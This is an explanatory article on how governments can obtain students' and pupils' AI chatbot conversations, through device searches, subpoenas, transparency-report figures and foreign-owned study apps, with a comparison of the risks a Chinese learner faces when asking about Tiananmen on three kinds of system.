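Police with an unlocked phone can read a chatbot's history without contacting the company. In 2025, prosecutors in Missouri charged a 19-year-old university student with vandalising cars. Their evidence included a ChatGPT conversation that police found on his phone after he agreed to a search. It wasn't a tutoring chat, but police could have read one just as easily.

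Border officers can do something similar. US Customs and Border Protection searched about 47,000 travellers' devices in the 2024 fiscal year, usually without a warrant. Its policy limits officers to what is stored on the device, so they could read a cached copy or screenshot of a chat, but a chat saved only on a company's servers should be out of reach.

A government can read encrypted messages on their way to a chatbot if it persuades people to install its security certificate, much as some schools install their own on the laptops they lend. Kazakhstan has tried this several times, and the makers of the main web browsers blocked its certificates in 2019 and 2020.

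### What the transparency reports count

The table shows the number of government requests and, in brackets, the number that led the company to disclose data. The figures come from OpenAI's reports for late 2024 and late 2025, its published 2026 totals, and a report by Anthropic.

| Company and period | Account details | Conversations and files | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
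| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 (not given) | 146 (not given) | 28 (not given) |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 (0) |

Government requests to OpenAI for conversations and for account details both rose about elevenfold in 18 months. ChatGPT's user base grew far less over the same period, so police have probably learned that chatbots hold useful evidence. The numbers are still tiny for a service with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts in the second half of 2025.

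Anthropic's figures are older. When Anthropic (2026) updated its transparency page on 23 July, its newest report still covered the second half of 2025.

These reports don't show which countries made the requests, how old the users were or what the investigations were about, so they can't show whether a repressive government has ever obtained a student's chats. They list national security demands only as ranges. OpenAI received between 0 and 249 in the second half of 2025, and Anthropic received between 0 and 99 in 2024.

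The counts also leave out what police find on devices and what companies report voluntarily. A voluntary report may reach police in another country. Interpol alerted Australian police to a man's chats with Claude, according to *Man arrested after allegedly discussing Sydney childcare mass shooting plans* (Singh, 2026).

### Learners at risk in democracies

The best-documented case of a foreign student involves an email account. Cornell University banned Amandla Thomas-Johnson, a British doctoral student, from campus after he spent five minutes at a protest at a job fair there in 2024. On 1 April 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) sent Google an administrative subpoena about him, according to a complaint by Trujillo (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The Intercept's *Google Fulfilled ICE Subpoena Demanding Student Journalist’s Bank and Credit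 Card Numbers* (2026) reports that ICE asked for his addresses, his card and bank account numbers, and a list of the Google services he used.

Google told him only after handing over what its lawyer called "basic subscriber information". ICE didn't ask for the content of his emails, and there is no sign that it obtained any chats. But a list of services could show whether a student uses Gemini, and account details could link the student to a chatbot account opened under another name.

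Advance notice can give users time to challenge a demand for their data. When ICE subpoenaed Meta about Thomas-Johnson's friend Momodou Taal, also at Cornell, Meta gave Taal ten days to challenge the subpoena in court, The Intercept (2025) reports. Taal found a lawyer, who challenged it successfully, according to Thomas-Johnson. OpenAI promises to notify users before it discloses their data unless the law forbids notice or the circumstances are exceptional. Google made a similar promise, which Trujillo accuses it of breaking.

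A pupil from a migrant family who writes a personal essay with an AI tutor might mention that her father has no papers, which gives the tutoring company information that immigration officers would want. This risk is inferred, as there is no known case of ICE obtaining such a chat. If the school supplied the account, officers might go to the school rather than the company, since Anthropic asks agencies to request data directly from its customers where possible. US law lets a school comply with a lawful subpoena for education records, though the school must usually try to tell the family first.

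State investigators can seek records that expose LGBTQ pupils, adding to the risk from school monitoring and parents' access to records. In 2023 the Texas attorney general demanded records from a Seattle children's hospital about Texan patients who had received gender-related care. The hospital sued, and Texas dropped the demand in 2024. Investigators could also demand a chatbot's record of a pupil asking about the same treatment, though no such request has become public.

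In 2022, in response to a warrant, Meta gave Nebraska police a 17-year-old's Facebook messages with her mother about abortion pills. The messages helped to convict the teenager, and she and her mother both later went to jail. American courts worked as intended in this case, so a working court system protects a learner only if the law does.

### Study apps from another country

ChatGPT is foreign-owned for most of the world's learners. OpenAI's Irish company serves people in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and its American company serves most others. The Irish company requires a court-authorised order before it gives the Irish authorities any user data, including account details, and it tells other governments to go through diplomatic or similar channels. A French pupil is therefore somewhat better protected than a British one, whose account details an American agency can get with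 a subpoena. But an American court might still order the American parent company to produce the French pupil's data if the parent controls it.

OpenAI's American company may also respond directly to some foreign governments' demands. A demand must be valid in the country that made it and consistent with American law and international human rights norms. A repressive state's demand for a student's questions about history should fail on human rights grounds. But OpenAI itself judges whether a demand meets human rights norms, and its reports don't list the governments whose demands it accepted.

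Parents in democracies often worry more about Chinese companies. In early 2025, DeepSeek's privacy policy stated that the company stored personal data in China. That April, South Korea's privacy regulator found that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' prompts, without their consent, to a company affiliated with ByteDance. ByteDance also owns Gauth, a homework app that solves problems from photos. Apple temporarily removed Gauth from its American app store in January 2025 under the law that also affected TikTok.

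There is no public evidence that Chinese officials have read learners' homework through either app. But ByteDance admitted in 2022 that employees had improperly obtained American journalists' TikTok data while looking for the source of leaks. Staff in one country could evidently reach the data of users in another, whatever the company had promised. A family choosing such an app has reason to check where its parent company is based as well as where its servers are.

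The same foreign app may be safer for one learner than another. A pupil in Ohio has little to fear from Chinese police unless she or her relatives have ties to China. A Chinese student who writes about her family's politics has more to fear from DeepSeek than from ChatGPT. But a Chinese student in Ohio worried about her American visa might reasonably prefer DeepSeek.

### A banned question on three systems

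Suppose a 19-year-old in mainland China asks an AI tutor how many people died in Beijing in June 1989, when the army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests. China's censors suppress discussion of the killings. She asks on 1 March 2027 and deletes the chat that evening.

| | Chinese tutor | ChatGPT through a VPN | Model on her own laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| What identifies her | A phone number registered in her name | Her email address, any payment details and the content of her chats | Possession of the laptop |
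| Where the chat is | The company's servers in China and her device | OpenAI's servers and her device | Her laptop and any backups |
| Who can compel disclosure | Chinese police, security agencies and regulators | American authorities; China only through OpenAI's foreign-request rules or a treaty | Anyone able to make her unlock it |
| Does deletion come in time? | Not if the company has flagged the chat | Usually, by 31 March | Yes, unless someone copies or recovers the file |

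The Chinese tutor would probably refuse to answer. *Controlling information in the age of AI*, by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF), describes censorship and state propaganda as built into Chinese chatbots. RSF tested DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen in simplified Chinese, with the accounts' location set to New York.

If the tutor refused to answer, her question would still be on the company's servers. Asking about 1989 isn't obviously "illegal activity", so the company may have no duty to report her. But it risks penalties for reporting too little and probably none for reporting too much. If it does report her, it must keep the relevant records, and the rules set no date for deleting them. Even if it ignores her question, its network logs from that evening could last until at least September.

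Chinese police would find it much harder to obtain the conversation from ChatGPT, but ChatGPT is also harder to use. OpenAI doesn't offer it in mainland China, so she would need a VPN to disguise her location, and she could be fined for using an unapproved one. OpenAI should erase the chat by 31 March. An American agency is unlikely to ask OpenAI to preserve her data over a history question, but if one did so on 20 March, OpenAI would keep the data until 18 June, or until 16 September with an extension. Her phone is the greater danger, because it may still hold the app, a screenshot or a notification after she has deleted the chat.

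A model that runs entirely on a learner's laptop doesn't send her question to anyone. However, many of the best downloadable models are Chinese and may refuse to answer or give the official version. Reporters Without Borders (RSF) tested online services, and downloaded copies may behave differently. Deleting the chat may not erase it, because forensic software can sometimes recover deleted files.

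A Russian student who asked about the Azov Regiment would face a clearer penalty, because Russia's search law explicitly covers people who use VPNs. No case appears to have tested whether asking a chatbot counts as searching for extremist material. The known cases, including that of a 22-year-old in Caucasian Knot's *A resident of Chechnya was fined for searching for extremist materials online*, concern online searches.

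### Protections and their gaps

Deleting chats quickly protects learners best when investigators are slow to request them. ICE sent its subpoena about Thomas-Johnson at least three months after the protest, so a company that erased chats after 30 days would no longer have had any from the time of the protest. Glukhikh was at a police station within hours, so no realistic retention period would have helped him. Even companies that delete chats quickly generally keep account details for as long as the account is open, and a preservation request or a legal duty to store data overrides a short retention period.

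Zero data retention leaves the model provider with no past conversations to disclose, though the tutoring company may still have them. A court that can't obtain past conversations might still be able to order a company to start recording a particular user.

An account without a name makes it harder to find a particular learner's chats. It protects her less once someone has the chats, because what she wrote may identify her. Paying by card can immediately link the account to her, and a learner in China usually can't open an anonymous account with a domestic company.

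Schools can take some precautions that learners can't, such as giving pupils accounts under random codes and keeping the list of names themselves, setting short deletion periods, and insisting on notice of government demands. A teacher can also let pupils research a dangerous topic without a chatbot. None of this helps much where the state runs the school, because officials can ask the school for the list of names.

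A local model runs on the learner's own computer, so no company holds chats that a government could demand by subpoena or under a security law. It is the strongest protection for a learner who owns a capable computer and knows how to set it up, but many pupils have only a phone or a school laptop. Screen-capture software on a school laptop can record the conversation anyway. A learner who fears a search should encrypt the disk, turn off cloud backups and keep no chat history, though police in some countries can legally require her to give up the password.
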